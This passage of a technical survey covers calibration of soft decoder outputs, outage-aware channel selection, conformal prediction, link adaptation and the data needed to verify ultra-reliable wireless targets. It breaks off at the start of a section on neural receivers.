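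Min-sum consists of comparisons and additions, so multiplying all the input LLRs by a common factor multiplies its messages by the same factor. *Self-Corrected Min-Sum decoding of LDPC codes* (2008) lists the resulting independence from errors in the noise estimate as an advantage. However, min-sum overestimates the messages from the checks, here 2 instead of 1.325. Some corrections for this make the decoder depend on the scale of the LLRs again. Offset min-sum, for example, subtracts a fixed amount from each message, which matters less when all the LLRs are twice as large. Clipping also makes decoding depend on the scale in chips that store each LLR in only a few bits.

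The harm that wrongly scaled LLRs do to a real code depends on how wrong the scale is. *Improved Quantum LDPC Decoding Strategies For The Misidentified Quantum Depolarizing Channel* (2012) reports a test of sum-product decoding on a conventional code of 2,040 bits. The block error rate (BLER) was not very sensitive to the assumed noise level, but assuming too little noise, which makes the LLRs overconfident, did more harm than assuming too much. Tasin and Arafat (2026), in *What does a learned post-equalizer correct in AFDM*, found much larger losses in a simulated link with a distorting amplifier. LLRs that were too large by a factor of at least two raised the required signal strength by 3.6 dB for one receiver and 5.5 dB for another. Some of that loss depends on the target error rate at which they measured it. With the wrong scaling, the error curves were almost flat near that target, so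 a small change in the error rate shifted the required signal strength by several decibels.

A decoder that has to stop early may work better with a scale other than the calibrated one. *On LLR Mismatch in Belief Propagation Decoding of Overcomplete QLDPC Codes* (2026) reports that deliberately underconfident LLRs cut the frame error rate of a quantum error-correcting code by up to a factor of 100. The decoder assumed a noise level of 0.10 when the real one was 0.001. The benefit began to fade when the decoder could run eight iterations instead of four. Quantum codes differ from radio codes, but Studer's radio simulations also used a separately tuned scale for each receiver. With ten iterations, one linear receiver did best with its LLRs multiplied by 0.90, while exact LLRs needed no change. An engineer who cares about lost blocks should therefore choose the scale by BLER and expect it to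 be close to the calibrated one, but not necessarily equal.

### Scaling some LLRs more than others

Suppose a block fails to decode and the phone sends it again. For one of its bits, the first reception gives an LLR of +2 and the second gives −1.5. The receiver adds them and gets +0.5, which means a 0 with 62% confidence. Suppose instead that the receiver doesn't account for some interference during the second reception and computes −3 instead of −1.5. The sum is then −1, which means a 1 with 73% confidence. If the receiver had doubled both LLRs, the sum would have been +1 and the decision would still have been a 0.

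Unequal scaling thus harms even decoders that are unaffected by scaling all inputs by the same factor, including maximum-likelihood and min-sum decoders. In this case, the harm occurs before decoding starts, because the decoder receives only the sum and cannot recover each reception's contribution.

The same thing happens within a single block when interference affects only some of the parallel frequencies. According to *Deep Learning for Joint Narrowband Interference Cancellation and Soft Demodulation in OFDM* (2026), conventional receivers ignore the interference left over after equalization, so the LLRs on the affected frequencies become overconfident or misleading. Decoding then takes more iterations or stalls, and the BLER no longer drops steeply as the signal improves.

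### Linear correction and its limits

Szczecinski lists three ways in which a receiver can end up with wrong LLRs: its model of the channel is inaccurate, it has estimated the model's parameters badly, or it has simplified the calculation to save effort. In principle one can correct the result by counting. If an LLR of 4 turns up about seven times as often for transmitted 0s as for transmitted 1s, the receiver should replace it with $\ln 7$, or about 2. In general,

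$$f(\ell)=\log\frac{p(\ell\mid \text{bit}=0)}{p(\ell\mid \text{bit}=1)}$$

where $p$ describes how often the receiver outputs the value $\ell$. This function can have any shape, and estimating it takes a lot of data. The classical remedy replaces it with a straight line through zero, which means multiplying each LLR by a factor $\alpha$. This is temperature scaling with $\alpha=1/T$.

If the LLRs of transmitted 0s follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, the exact correction is linear, with slope $\alpha=2\mu/v$. For correct LLRs, the variance is twice the mean, so $\alpha=1$. Doubling the LLRs doubles the mean and quadruples the variance, so $\alpha=1/2$, which undoes the doubling.

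For other distributions, Szczecinski derived a factor $\alpha$ from the probability that a maximum-likelihood decoder mistakes one codeword for another. To compute it, one finds the $s$ that minimizes the average of $e^{-sL}$ over transmitted 0s and sets $\alpha=2s$. Correct LLRs give $s=1/2$, so $\alpha=1$. Unlike a single temperature, this method gives each group of bits its own factor, which restores the balance between groups.

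In Szczecinski's example, a two-point signal of amplitude $h$ meets an interferer of amplitude $g$ that also sends +1s and −1s. The receiver computes its log-likelihood ratios (LLRs) as if the interferer were absent. When there is little noise, the received values for a +1 cluster around $h+g$ and $h-g$, and nearly all the errors come from the cluster closer to zero. The correct scaling factor for the LLRs then approaches $1-g/h$, so they should be halved if the interferer has half the signal's amplitude. Treating the interferer as additional Gaussian noise makes the LLRs too small.

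In simulations with a fading signal, factors computed separately for each bit partly closed the gap to the exact LLRs. Szczecinski also tried the Gaussian treatment, which here multiplies every LLR by the same number. This did not change the results of a maximum-likelihood decoder but improved those of an iterative turbo decoder, as expected from the theory.

Part of the gap remains because the exact correction is a curve, and no straight line fits it well when the interferer is strong and the noise is low. A linear correction also leaves a wrong bit wrong and only lowers the high confidence assigned to it.

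The other difficulty is determining which correction factor applies to which bit. Szczecinski's receiver has the signal and interference strengths for every bit. A neural receiver in unfamiliar conditions may have no comparable information to identify the bits it is overconfident about. If it has only the LLR, it will apply the same correction to every value of −3, whether or not that value is inflated.

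### Choosing a channel by its predicted outage

In network control above the link, a program compares the confidence values with a threshold and acts on the result, whereas a decoder would weigh them. Simmons, Simmons and Yacoub (2023), in *Outage Performance and Novel Loss Function for an ML-Assisted Resource Allocation*, analysed a simple program of this kind, and Raina, Simmons and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Not to Trust*, worked out how calibration affects it.

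One user has $n$ channels, such as frequency bands, and checks them in a fixed order. For each channel, a neural network takes a series of past measurements and outputs a probability $q$ that the channel will be in outage, meaning it will not carry the rate the user needs over the next few time steps. The user takes the first channel whose $q$ is at or below a threshold. If the first $n-1$ channels all fail, the user takes the last one, whatever its $q$.

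Let $P$ be the outage probability of a channel picked at random, $F$ the share of channels that the predictor accepts, and $a$ the outage probability of the accepted channels. The predictor rejects the first $n-1$ channels with probability $(1-F)^{n-1}$. The user then gets the last channel, which fails with probability $P$, because the state of the other channels gives no information about it. Otherwise the user holds an accepted channel, which fails with probability $a$. The outage probability of the whole system is therefore

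$$P_n = P\,(1-F)^{n-1} + a\,\big[1-(1-F)^{n-1}\big]$$

Suppose there are four channels, a base outage of 10%, and a predictor that accepts 60% of channels. It rejects the first three with probability $0.4^3=0.064$. If the accepted channels fail 1% of the time, the system's outage is $0.1\times0.064+0.01\times0.936$, or about 1.6%. If they fail 5% of the time, it is about 5.3%. An engineer who relied on a stated failure rate of 1% when the true rate was 5% would get more than three times the planned number of outages, and could not detect the error from the predictor's output.

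The formula also shows why a stricter threshold can increase outage. Suppose the predictor accepts only 10% of channels, and these fail just 0.1% of the time. It rejects all of the first three channels with probability 0.73, so the user usually gets the last one unchecked. The system's outage is 7.3%, although the accepted channels fail a tenth as often as in the 1.6% case. Simmons and colleagues warn that training a predictor only to minimize outage on the channels it accepts can produce one that rejects every channel. They designed a loss function from the full formula instead.

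Adding channels lowers the risk of running out of choices. With a 60% acceptance rate and a 10% base outage rate, it takes 12 channels to bring that part of the formula below $10^{-5}$, the general target for ultra-reliable low-latency communication (URLLC). The accepted channels would still have to be almost that reliable.

### Three theorems about calibration

Let $A(q)$ be the actual outage frequency among channels to which the predictor assigns outage probability $q$. Perfect calibration means $A(q)=q$ for every $q$. The first theorem of Raina and colleagues shows that, under perfect calibration, the unknown quantities in the formula are averages of the predictor's output. The base outage $P$ is the average prediction over all channels, and $a$ is the average over the accepted ones. Every accepted prediction is at or below the threshold, so $a$ is too. With very many channels, the user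 almost always finds an acceptable one, so the system's outage stays at or below the threshold.

This lets engineers set the threshold to the outage they can tolerate, provided there are many channels. With four channels, 60% acceptance and a threshold of 1%, the theorem only guarantees an outage below about 1.6%, because the user sometimes has to take the last channel.

Another theorem says when a predictor helps at all. Subtracting $P$ from both sides of the outage formula gives

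$$P_n-P=(a-P)\,\big[1-(1-F)^{n-1}\big]$$

so the system beats a random choice exactly when $a<P$. Since $P$ is a weighted average over accepted and rejected channels, this is the same as saying that the accepted channels fail less often than the rejected ones. Even the predictor whose accepted channels fail 5% of the time passes, because its rejected channels must then fail 17.5% of the time to make up the 10% average. A badly calibrated predictor can thus be useful.

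A perfectly calibrated predictor can fail to reduce the outage. If the base outage is 10%, a predictor that assigns a 10% outage probability to every channel is perfectly calibrated, but it accepts either all the channels or none, and the outage stays at 10%. A perfectly calibrated predictor improves the outage only if some of its predictions fall on each side of the threshold, although Raina and colleagues write that it necessarily does so.

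Their remaining theorem is that recalibration cannot lower the minimum achievable outage. Recalibration computes the new score from the old one alone, so it cannot add information about the channel's future. If the new score rises whenever the old one does, accepting channels with a new score below 1% is the same as accepting channels with an old score below some other threshold, perhaps 30%. An engineer could find the same rule by trying every threshold on the old score. Recalibration saves the engineer that search, and it does change which channels are accepted at a fixed threshold.

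Raina and colleagues state the theorem for any recalibration, but their proof assumes that every threshold on the new score corresponds to one on the old, which is true only if the recalibration preserves order. For example, a predictor might assign 20% to half of the channels, which fail 19% of the time, and 80% to the other half, which fail 1% of the time. The base outage is 10%, and with four channels no threshold on these scores gets below it, since the user can accept only the worse half, everything or nothing. A recalibration that maps 80% to 1% and 20% to 19% reverses the order, so a threshold between the new scores lets the user accept only the better half and brings the outage down to 2.1%. Trained predictors rarely have their scores this badly reversed, so the theorem is still a good guide in practice.

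*Safety-Flag* (2026) reports an example of the order-preserving case from another field, language models that moderate online content. Temperature scaling cut the models' calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing their false alarms, their misses or the ranking of items by confidence. To improve the ranking, a correction needs information beyond the score. Szczecinski's per-bit factors, for example, depend on how much interference each bit suffered.

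### Recalibration in simulation

Raina and colleagues tested the theory on simulated Rayleigh fading channels for a moving user. Their small recurrent network took 100 past samples of a channel and predicted the next ten. They trained one version with the outage loss function of Simmons and colleagues and another with cross-entropy, and averaged the results over ten training runs.

They recalibrated both versions with Platt scaling and with isotonic regression, each fitted to held-out data. Platt scaling converts the predicted probability to its log-odds $z$ and outputs $\sigma(mz+n)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $m$ and $n$ are fitted. Temperature scaling is the special case without the offset $n$, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes. The offset is useful for rare events because it can move all the predictions up or down together. Isotonic regression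 fits a non-decreasing step function, with the number of steps determined by the data. It can follow errors of any shape, but it gives all channels on the same step the same score, so it may lose some of the ranking.

The table gives the Brier scores for a system with four channels. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for an outage and 0 otherwise, so lower is better.

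| Training loss | Signal-to-noise ratio | Before recalibration | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage loss | 2 dB | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Outage loss | 8 dB | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Cross-entropy | 2 dB | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Cross-entropy | 8 dB | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Cross-entropy rewards correct probabilities, so recalibration did little for the network trained with it. The outage loss rewards good choices at one threshold, so it doesn't train the network to output accurate probabilities away from that threshold. Low Brier scores can be misleading when outages are rare. If 1% of channels fail, a predictor that always outputs 1% scores about 0.01 but doesn't help choose between channels. Raina and colleagues also plotted reliability diagrams with logarithmic bins, which make small probabilities visible. These diagrams showed that Platt scaling worked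 mainly for probabilities above 1%, while isotonic regression also corrected lower ones.

Consistent with the theorem, recalibration did not change the minimum outage. At 2 dB, the version trained with the outage loss reached that minimum at a threshold of 0.5 before isotonic regression and 0.001 after it. A raw score of 0.5 from this network evidently corresponded to a risk of roughly one in a thousand. Anyone who had treated the raw scores as probabilities and set the threshold at 0.001 would have rejected far too many channels.

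Their example of a service-level agreement allows at most one outage in 100 transmissions. For a setting with a higher required rate and a signal-to-noise ratio of 6 dB, they read off a threshold of 0.2 on the recalibrated score, which meets this target if there are enough channels. The threshold can be 20 times the target because the outage equals the average prediction among the accepted channels, and most of these predictions are far below 0.2. A threshold of 0.01 would also meet the target, but it would reject more channels. The agreement covers only the average, so some users will transmit on a channel with a predicted failure risk of nearly 20%, which may be unacceptable if the message is an emergency stop.

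Raina and colleagues also describe a video demonstration on simulated channels, with the threshold fixed at 0.5 and no recalibration. The picture failed 0.1% of the time with the outage loss, 3.2% with cross-entropy, and 6.8% when the system always took the first channel. Cross-entropy trains the model to estimate the probability of failure, so with a threshold of 0.5 the system accepts channels with up to a 50% risk of failure. When Raina and colleagues lowered the threshold in their other simulations, the gap narrowed, and in some cases cross-entropy did slightly better.

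### The meaning of "under-confidence" and the assumptions behind the formula

Raina and colleagues call a predictor "under-confident" when $A(q)>q$, meaning outages happen more often than it predicts. The name makes sense if $q$ is confidence in an outage, but it can mislead readers because this is the dangerous direction of error. If the predicted outage risk is 1% and the real risk is 5%, the predictor assigns a 99% probability to the channel working, but the channel works only 95% of the time. By the usual definition this is overconfidence, with a temperature of about 1.6. Their "over-confidence" is an overstated outage risk. It makes the user pass up good channels, which wastes capacity and, when there are few channels to choose from, can also increase outages by forcing the user onto the last one.

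The theory covers a single user who has recent measurements of all the channels and doesn't compete with anyone for them. In the simulations, the training, recalibration and test data all came from the same fading model, so the results don't measure calibration after a distribution shift.

The formula also assumes independent and identically distributed channels. Simmons and colleagues made this assumption to simplify the analysis and left other cases for later. Real channels often fail together, for instance when a truck blocks the path to the base station on every frequency. When the predictor has rejected three such channels, the fourth is probably bad too, so the formula understates the outage. In the extreme case, all four channels are always in the same state, so the predictor accepts or rejects them all at once, and the outage in the example rises from 1.6% back to 10%, however well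 calibrated the predictor is.

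## Theory: what conformal prediction guarantees and how much data rare failures require

The guarantee for an outage threshold holds only if the predictor is calibrated. Conformal prediction provides a guarantee for any predictor, however badly calibrated, but the guarantee applies to a set of answers instead of a single one.

### Split conformal prediction step by step

The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained predictor and a calibration set of $n$ held-out cases with known answers. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give a recipe of four steps:

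1. Take any measure of uncertainty the predictor provides, such as its probabilities.
2. Turn it into a score $s(x,y)$ that is larger when the answer $y$ fits the input $x$ less well, for instance one minus the probability of $y$.
3. Choose a tolerable miss rate $\alpha$, compute the score of the true answer in each calibration case, and take the $k$-th smallest as the threshold, where $k=\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$.
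4. For a new input, include every candidate answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

Suppose a base station with four beams uses a neural network to predict which is best for a phone, and an engineer tolerates a miss rate of 20%. In nine calibration cases, the network gave the beam that turned out best probabilities of 0.92, 0.85, 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.58, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.08. Each score is one minus that probability. Here $k=\lceil 0.8\times10\rceil=8$, and the eighth smallest score is 0.70, so the set for a new phone includes every beam with a probability of at least 0.30. At a miss rate of 10%, $k$ is 9 and the threshold rises to 0.92, so the set includes every beam with a probability of at least 0.08.

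| Predicted probabilities of beams 1 to 4 | Set at 80% coverage | Set at 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.06, 0.03, 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.55, 0.32, 0.09, 0.04 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 0.28, 0.27, 0.25, 0.20 | none | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

In the last row, the 80% set is empty even though the network is least certain there. An empty set always misses the true answer, but the guarantee allows for such misses. Angelopoulos and Bates warn that sets built from this score tend to cover hard cases too rarely and easy ones too often. They describe an alternative called adaptive prediction sets, whose score adds up the probabilities from the most likely answer down to the true one.

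Cohen and colleagues, who tested conformal prediction on several radio tasks, apply the same steps to received symbols. The candidates are the points of the symbol grid, and the score is $-\log p$. This score produces the same sets as $1-p$ because both fall as $p$ rises and so rank all cases identically.

### The coverage theorem

If the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, the set $C(X)$ for a new input $X$ contains the true answer $Y$ with probability

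$$1-\alpha\;\le\;\Pr\big(Y\in C(X)\big)\;\le\;1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

The upper limit also requires that no two scores tie. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, prove the lower limit in several ways, all using ranks. In the beam example, there are ten scores: the nine calibration scores and the score of the new phone's best beam. Exchangeability makes every order of the ten equally likely, so the new score has a 1 in 10 chance of each rank. It lies at or below the eighth smallest calibration score exactly when it is among the eight smallest of the ten, which has probability 8/10, the coverage the engineer asked for.

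This argument doesn't depend on how good the network's probabilities are. An overconfident network more often gives the true beam a tiny probability, which raises the threshold and enlarges the sets. A useless network still achieves the same coverage, but its sets are too large to help.

Splitting the data leaves fewer cases for training, because the calibration cases cannot also train the network. Cohen and colleagues describe a cross-validation variant that uses every case for both training and calibration, but it requires training several networks and guarantees only that the miss rate stays below roughly $2\alpha$.

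### Averages over inputs and calibration sets

The main gap in the guarantee is that it covers the average over a population, not each group within it. Angelopoulos and Bates illustrate this with two groups that make up 90% and 10% of a population. In a radio network, for example, 90% of the phones might have a clear view of the base station while 10% are behind a building. If the prediction sets always contain the best beam for the first group and never for the second, coverage is 90%, which meets a 90% target. Similarly, with a tolerated miss rate of one in 100,000, predictions could fail every time in a channel state that occurs once in 100,000 transmissions.

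Ideally, the chosen coverage would hold for every input, but *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that this is impossible without assumptions about the data, unless the prediction set always includes every answer. Engineers can come closer by dividing the inputs into groups and computing a separate threshold for each. The guarantee then holds within each group, but each group needs its own calibration set, and engineers must choose suitable groups beforehand.

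The channel states that the guarantee covers depend on where the calibration cases come from. Cohen and colleagues treat the channel conditions as a hidden variable and assume that, once its value is fixed, the cases are independent draws from one distribution. If an engineer calibrates on pilots from the same frame as the new symbol, all of them share one channel state, and the guarantee holds for that state. Pooling cases from many frames and phones provides more data than the few pilots in one frame, but the guarantee then holds only on average over their channel states.

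The theorem also averages over calibration sets. An engineer who calibrates once and keeps the threshold gets a coverage that depends on which cases happened to be in the set. For continuous scores, this coverage follows a beta distribution, whatever the predictor and the data:

$$\text{coverage}\sim\text{Beta}(n+1-l,\;l),\qquad l=\lfloor(n+1)\alpha\rfloor$$

With the nine beam cases, coverage averages 80%, but about one calibration set in five would give less than 70%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend around 1,000 calibration cases for ordinary uses, which typically puts coverage between 88% and 92% when the target is 90%.

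Distribution shift removes the guarantee. Suppose the nine calibration phones stood still and the next ones are in moving cars, where the network scores the best beam below the 0.30 threshold in 40% of cases. Coverage is then 60%, but the sets look the same as before. Two older remedies need information that a radio rarely has. One reweights the calibration cases, which requires knowing how much more likely each input has become. The other sets the threshold for a miss rate low enough to allow for any shift up to a given size, which requires knowing how large the shift could be.

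### The online version

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed learning the correction from the misses themselves. At each step $t$, their method builds the set with a working miss rate $\alpha_t$ instead of the target $\alpha$. Once the true answer is known, it sets $\text{err}_t$ to 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and updates

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-\text{err}_t)$$

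where $\gamma$ is a fixed step size. A miss lowers the working rate by $\gamma(1-\alpha)$, which enlarges the next set. A hit raises it by $\gamma\alpha$, which shrinks the next set a little.

The guarantee for this rule needs no assumption about the data, not even exchangeability. When $\alpha_t$ is below 0, the set includes every answer, so there can be no miss and $\alpha_t$ goes up. When it is above 1, the set is empty, so there must be a miss and $\alpha_t$ goes down. The working rate therefore never leaves the range from $-\gamma$ to $1+\gamma$. Adding up all the updates gives $\alpha_{T+1}=\alpha_1+\gamma\sum(\alpha-\text{err}_t)$, and since the left side is bounded, so is the sum:

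$$\Big|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\alpha\Big|\le\frac{\max\{\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma}{T\gamma}$$

Gibbs and Candès used $\gamma=0.005$ and a target of 10% in their experiments on stock prices, which gives a bound of $181/T$. The miss rate can therefore be as high as 28% over the first 1,000 steps, and is guaranteed to be within one percentage point of the target after 18,100. A larger $\gamma$ tightens the bound and makes the method react faster to a shift, but makes the sets swing between too large and too small. *Guaranteed Dynamic Scheduling of Ultra-Reliable Low-Latency Traffic via Conformal Prediction* (Cohen, Park and colleagues, 2023) uses the same update to decide how much capacity to reserve for urgent packets.

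### Outer-loop link adaptation has the same update

Mobile networks were using a rule of this form long before 2021. As Wiesmayr, Maggi and colleagues (2025), in *SALAD*, explain, outer-loop link adaptation has been the industry standard since 3G, and its mechanism goes back to power control in the 1990s. An inner loop takes the latest estimate of signal quality in decibels and looks up the fastest setting that should keep the BLER at or below the target $\tau$. The outer loop adds an offset $\Delta$ to the estimate. After a success it raises the offset by $\Delta^{\text{ACK}}$, and after a failure it lowers it by $\Delta^{\text{NACK}}$, with the two steps in the ratio

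$$\Delta^{\text{ACK}}=\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}\,\Delta^{\text{NACK}}$$

Write $N_t=1$ for a failed block and $N_t=0$ for a successful one, and let $\eta=\Delta^{\text{NACK}}/(1-\tau)$. The upward step is then $\eta\tau$ and the downward step $\eta(1-\tau)$, so a single line covers both cases:

$$\Delta_{t+1}=\Delta_t+\eta\,(\tau-N_t)$$

This is the update of Gibbs and Candès with other letters.

| | Online conformal prediction | Outer-loop link adaptation |
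|---|---|---|
| Adjusted quantity | Working miss rate $\alpha_t$ | Offset $\Delta_t$ in dB |
| Target | Miss rate $\alpha$ | BLER $\tau$ |
| Response to a failure | Larger set | Slower, safer setting |
| Most cautious option | Every answer, which cannot miss | Slowest setting, which can still fail |

*LOLLA* (2026) gives default steps of 0.1 dB up and 1.0 dB down. With these steps, the offset stops drifting on average at a BLER of $0.1/1.1$, or about 9.1%. A BLER of exactly 10% would require an upward step of 0.111 dB.

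The last row of the table limits how far the conformal guarantee carries over. Adding up the updates of the offset gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}N_t-\tau=\frac{\Delta_1-\Delta_{T+1}}{\eta T}$$

so the average failure rate approaches the target as long as the offset stays within a fixed range. In conformal prediction it must, because a set with every answer never misses. A radio link has no such option. If a truck blocks the signal and even the slowest setting fails, the offset keeps falling and the failure rate stays above the target for as long as the blockage lasts.

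Late feedback can also make the signal-quality estimate too low. Wiesmayr and colleagues describe a channel that deteriorates while several blocks are still in flight. The base station learns of all their failures only afterwards and lowers the offset for each one. With the default steps, five failures lower the estimate by 5 dB, possibly far below the true signal quality, and it takes 50 successes to bring it back. Their algorithm, SALAD, changes its estimate more when an outcome is more surprising. In over-the-air tests in a shielded chamber, it achieved up to 15% higher throughput than several versions of the standard rule and still met the BLER target.

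### Long-run averages and bursts of failures

Both guarantees concern the rate of failures, regardless of when they occur. A link that delivers 900 blocks and then loses 100 in a row has a BLER of 10%. A conformal predictor could reach 90% coverage while ignoring its input, by returning every possible answer nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time. A car that sends 50 messages a second takes about five and a half hours to send a million. If ten are lost, the loss rate is one in 100,000 whether the losses are scattered or consecutive, but ten consecutive losses interrupt the car's messages for a fifth of a second.

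A strict long-run guarantee can also create instability. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, compare online methods with an ideal predictor that has exactly the right miss probability at every step. With a 10% miss probability, the ideal predictor misses 1,000 times on average over 10,000 steps, with a standard deviation of 30. After a million steps, the standard deviation is 300. In contrast, an online rule that moves the score threshold directly, with scores between 0 and 1 and a constant step of 0.05, is guaranteed to keep the number of misses within 21 of the target, however long it runs. To do this, it must enlarge the sets after a few chance misses and shrink them after a run of hits, so the probability of a miss keeps moving around 10% even when nothing about the data has changed.

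Gui and colleagues determine when this penalty arises. They require the average miss rate after $T$ steps to differ from the target by at most a constant times $T^{-\beta}$. For $\beta$ up to 1/2, this limit allows for ordinary random variation in the misses, and a method can satisfy it on any data while matching split conformal prediction on stable data, up to a constant factor. For larger $\beta$, the accumulated disagreement with the ideal predictor must grow at least as fast as $T^\beta$. The constant-step rule has $\beta=1$, the strictest case. Their alternative uses ordinary split conformal sets and overrides them only when the running count of misses is about to violate the limit.

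The same instability shows up in link adaptation. In a simulation by Wiesmayr and colleagues, a large step followed sudden signal changes quickly but made the setting fluctuate once the channel was stable, while a small step reacted slowly. They conclude that no fixed step works well everywhere. Statisticians have also worked on slow adaptation. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) bounds the coverage error over short periods, if coverage changes smoothly with the working miss rate. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) attributes slow adaptation to earlier methods never revising old prediction errors, and presents a method that revises them after each new observation.

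### Sample sizes for one failure in 100,000

In the beam example, a miss rate of 5% would require the tenth smallest of nine scores. No such score exists, so the threshold is infinite and the set always includes all four beams. A finite threshold requires $k\le n$, which means

$$(1-\alpha)(n+1)\le n\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac1\alpha-1$$

At the general URLLC target, $\alpha=10^{-5}$, the minimum is 99,999 calibration cases. If software returns the largest score when it has fewer, it will produce finite sets that look normal, but with 999 cases their average miss rate can be as high as one in 1,000.

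Even 99,999 cases only secure the average. The threshold is then the largest calibration score, and the probability that a given calibration set leads to a miss rate above $\alpha$ is $(1-\alpha)^n$, or about 37%. To push this down to 5%, the engineer needs

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-10^{-5})}\approx 299{,}572$$

The same number applies to acceptance testing. If a link fails more often than once in 100,000 messages, the probability that 299,572 independent messages all succeed is below 5%. A test of about 300,000 messages without an error therefore shows with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below the target. If one message fails, the test needs about 474,000 messages in total.

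At 50 messages a second, sending 300,000 messages takes 100 minutes, but consecutive messages meet nearly the same channel and are not independent. If the channel changes enough to give an independent result only once a second, the test takes about three and a half days. Testing for a failure rate of one in a billion, the strictest URLLC figure that researchers discuss, requires three billion messages, which would take almost two years at 50 a second even if all were independent.

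The online rules have the same problem. With $\gamma=0.005$ and a target of $10^{-5}$, the bound of Gibbs and Candès takes 20 million steps to shrink to the size of the target. If the rule starts at the target and soon misses once, $\alpha_t$ falls below zero and takes about 100,000 steps to recover, and until then every set includes every possible answer. For the same target, outer-loop link adaptation with a downward step of 1 dB would need an upward step of 0.00001 dB, so at 50 messages a second one failure would slow the link down for about half an hour.

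### Statistical learning for URLLC

Angjelichinoski, Trillingsgaard and Popovski (2018), in *A Statistical Learning Approach to Ultra-Reliable Low Latency Communication*, studied this problem for a transmitter that chooses a data rate after measuring the channel $n$ times. They ignored interference and counted a transmission as an outage when the rate exceeds $\log_2(1+Y)$, where $Y$ is the received power. If the transmitter knew the distribution of $Y$, it could calculate the highest rate with an outage probability of $\varepsilon$. Because it has only $n$ measurements, the outage probability of the rate it chooses is random, so a requirement such as "one in 100,000" must also specify the probability that the chosen rate meets it.

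They propose two ways to state the reliability requirement. Averaged reliability limits the mean outage probability over all the sets of channel measurements the transmitter might have collected, which suits a vehicle that measures the channel again before each transmission. Probably correct reliability requires, with a chosen confidence such as 95%, that the set actually collected leads to an outage probability of at most $\varepsilon$. This suits a factory where one set of measurements is used for many later transmissions.

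If the transmitter sets its rate by the $l$-th smallest of $n$ measured powers, the mean outage is $l/(n+1)$ for every smooth distribution of the power. This is split conformal prediction with the negative power as the score, and it needs the same amounts of data: 99,999 measurements for a mean outage of $10^{-5}$, and 299,572 for 95% confidence that the outage is at most $10^{-5}$. With fewer measurements, only a rate of zero meets the requirement, which corresponds to a prediction set that contains every possible answer.

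Angjelichinoski and colleagues' first solution to this problem is to assume a type of fading. For Rayleigh fading, the only unknown is the average power, and in their simulations fewer than ten measurements gave nearly the same throughput as perfect knowledge under averaged reliability. But so few measurements don't show how often rare deep fades occur, so that frequency comes entirely from the assumed formula. They also approximate the effect of a wrong assumption at a target of $10^{-5}$. Nakagami fading is a more general family in which a parameter $m$ below 1 means deeper fades than Rayleigh.

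| True channel | Mean outage when the transmitter assumes Rayleigh fading |
|---|---|
| Rayleigh | 1 in 100,000 |
| Rician, direct path five times as strong as the reflections | 1 in 2.5 million |
| Nakagami, $m=0.8$ | 9 in 100,000 |
| Nakagami, $m=0.5$ | 250 in 100,000 |

With a strong direct path, the transmitter is safe but wastes capacity. With $m=0.5$, it exceeds the target 250 times over.

### Extrapolating from the tail

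Extreme-value theory, the statistics of rare highs and lows, allows a weaker assumption. For a large class of distributions, the probability of a very low received power follows a power law:

$$\Pr(Y\le y)\approx c\,y^{1/\kappa}\quad\text{for small } y$$

The transmitter then needs to know only $c$ and $\kappa$, which Angjelichinoski and colleagues estimate from the smallest measurements, for example the lowest 1%. Rayleigh fading has $\kappa=1$, so power is a thousand times less likely to fall below a level that is a thousand times (30 dB) lower. The transmitter can therefore extrapolate from the level that 1% of measurements fall below to the level that 0.001% would fall below, without having observed power that low.

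Suppose it has 10,000 measurements, a tenth of what the assumption-free method needs, and uses the lowest 100. Its estimate of $\kappa$ will typically be off by about 10%. If it estimates 0.9 when the true value is 1, it goes down 27 dB instead of 30, and the outage is 2 in 100,000, twice the target. An estimate of 1.1 gives half the target outage. This error would be acceptable for many purposes, provided the power law already holds at the 1% level.

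That condition can fail when the direct path is strong. In a simulation of this case with a million measurements and a target of one in 10,000, the tail method missed both kinds of reliability requirement, although wrongly assuming Rayleigh fading had been safe there. With a strong direct path, the received power is rarely low, and even the lowest 1% of measurements lie outside the range where the power law is accurate. More data helps only if the transmitter also uses a smaller share of it. Angjelichinoski and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives no strict guarantee, but argue that an approximate one may be preferable where the exact method needs too many samples. The theory also assumes independent measurements from an unchanging environment. It covers only fading, so the extrapolated tail does not account for a jammer or a failing amplifier that never appeared during the measurements.

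*Predictive Rate Selection for Ultra-Reliable Communication using Statistical Radio Maps* (2022) instead reduces the burden by sharing measurements between locations. It collects many samples at a few locations, estimates the safe rate at each, and uses a statistical map to predict the safe rate elsewhere, with a larger safety margin where the prediction is less certain. In simulations, these rates met the reliability target much more often than those from a simpler scheme. The method assumes an unchanging propagation environment and exact knowledge of the device's location, and it still requires many samples at each measured location.

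## Simulations of neural receivers outside their training conditions

Conformal prediction and rate selection from channel measurements both assume that operating conditions resemble those under which the data were collected. Several research groups have simulated how neural receivers perform when operating conditions differ from those in training. Simulation suits this question because researchers can change one condition at a time.

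### One public receiver in 16 scenarios

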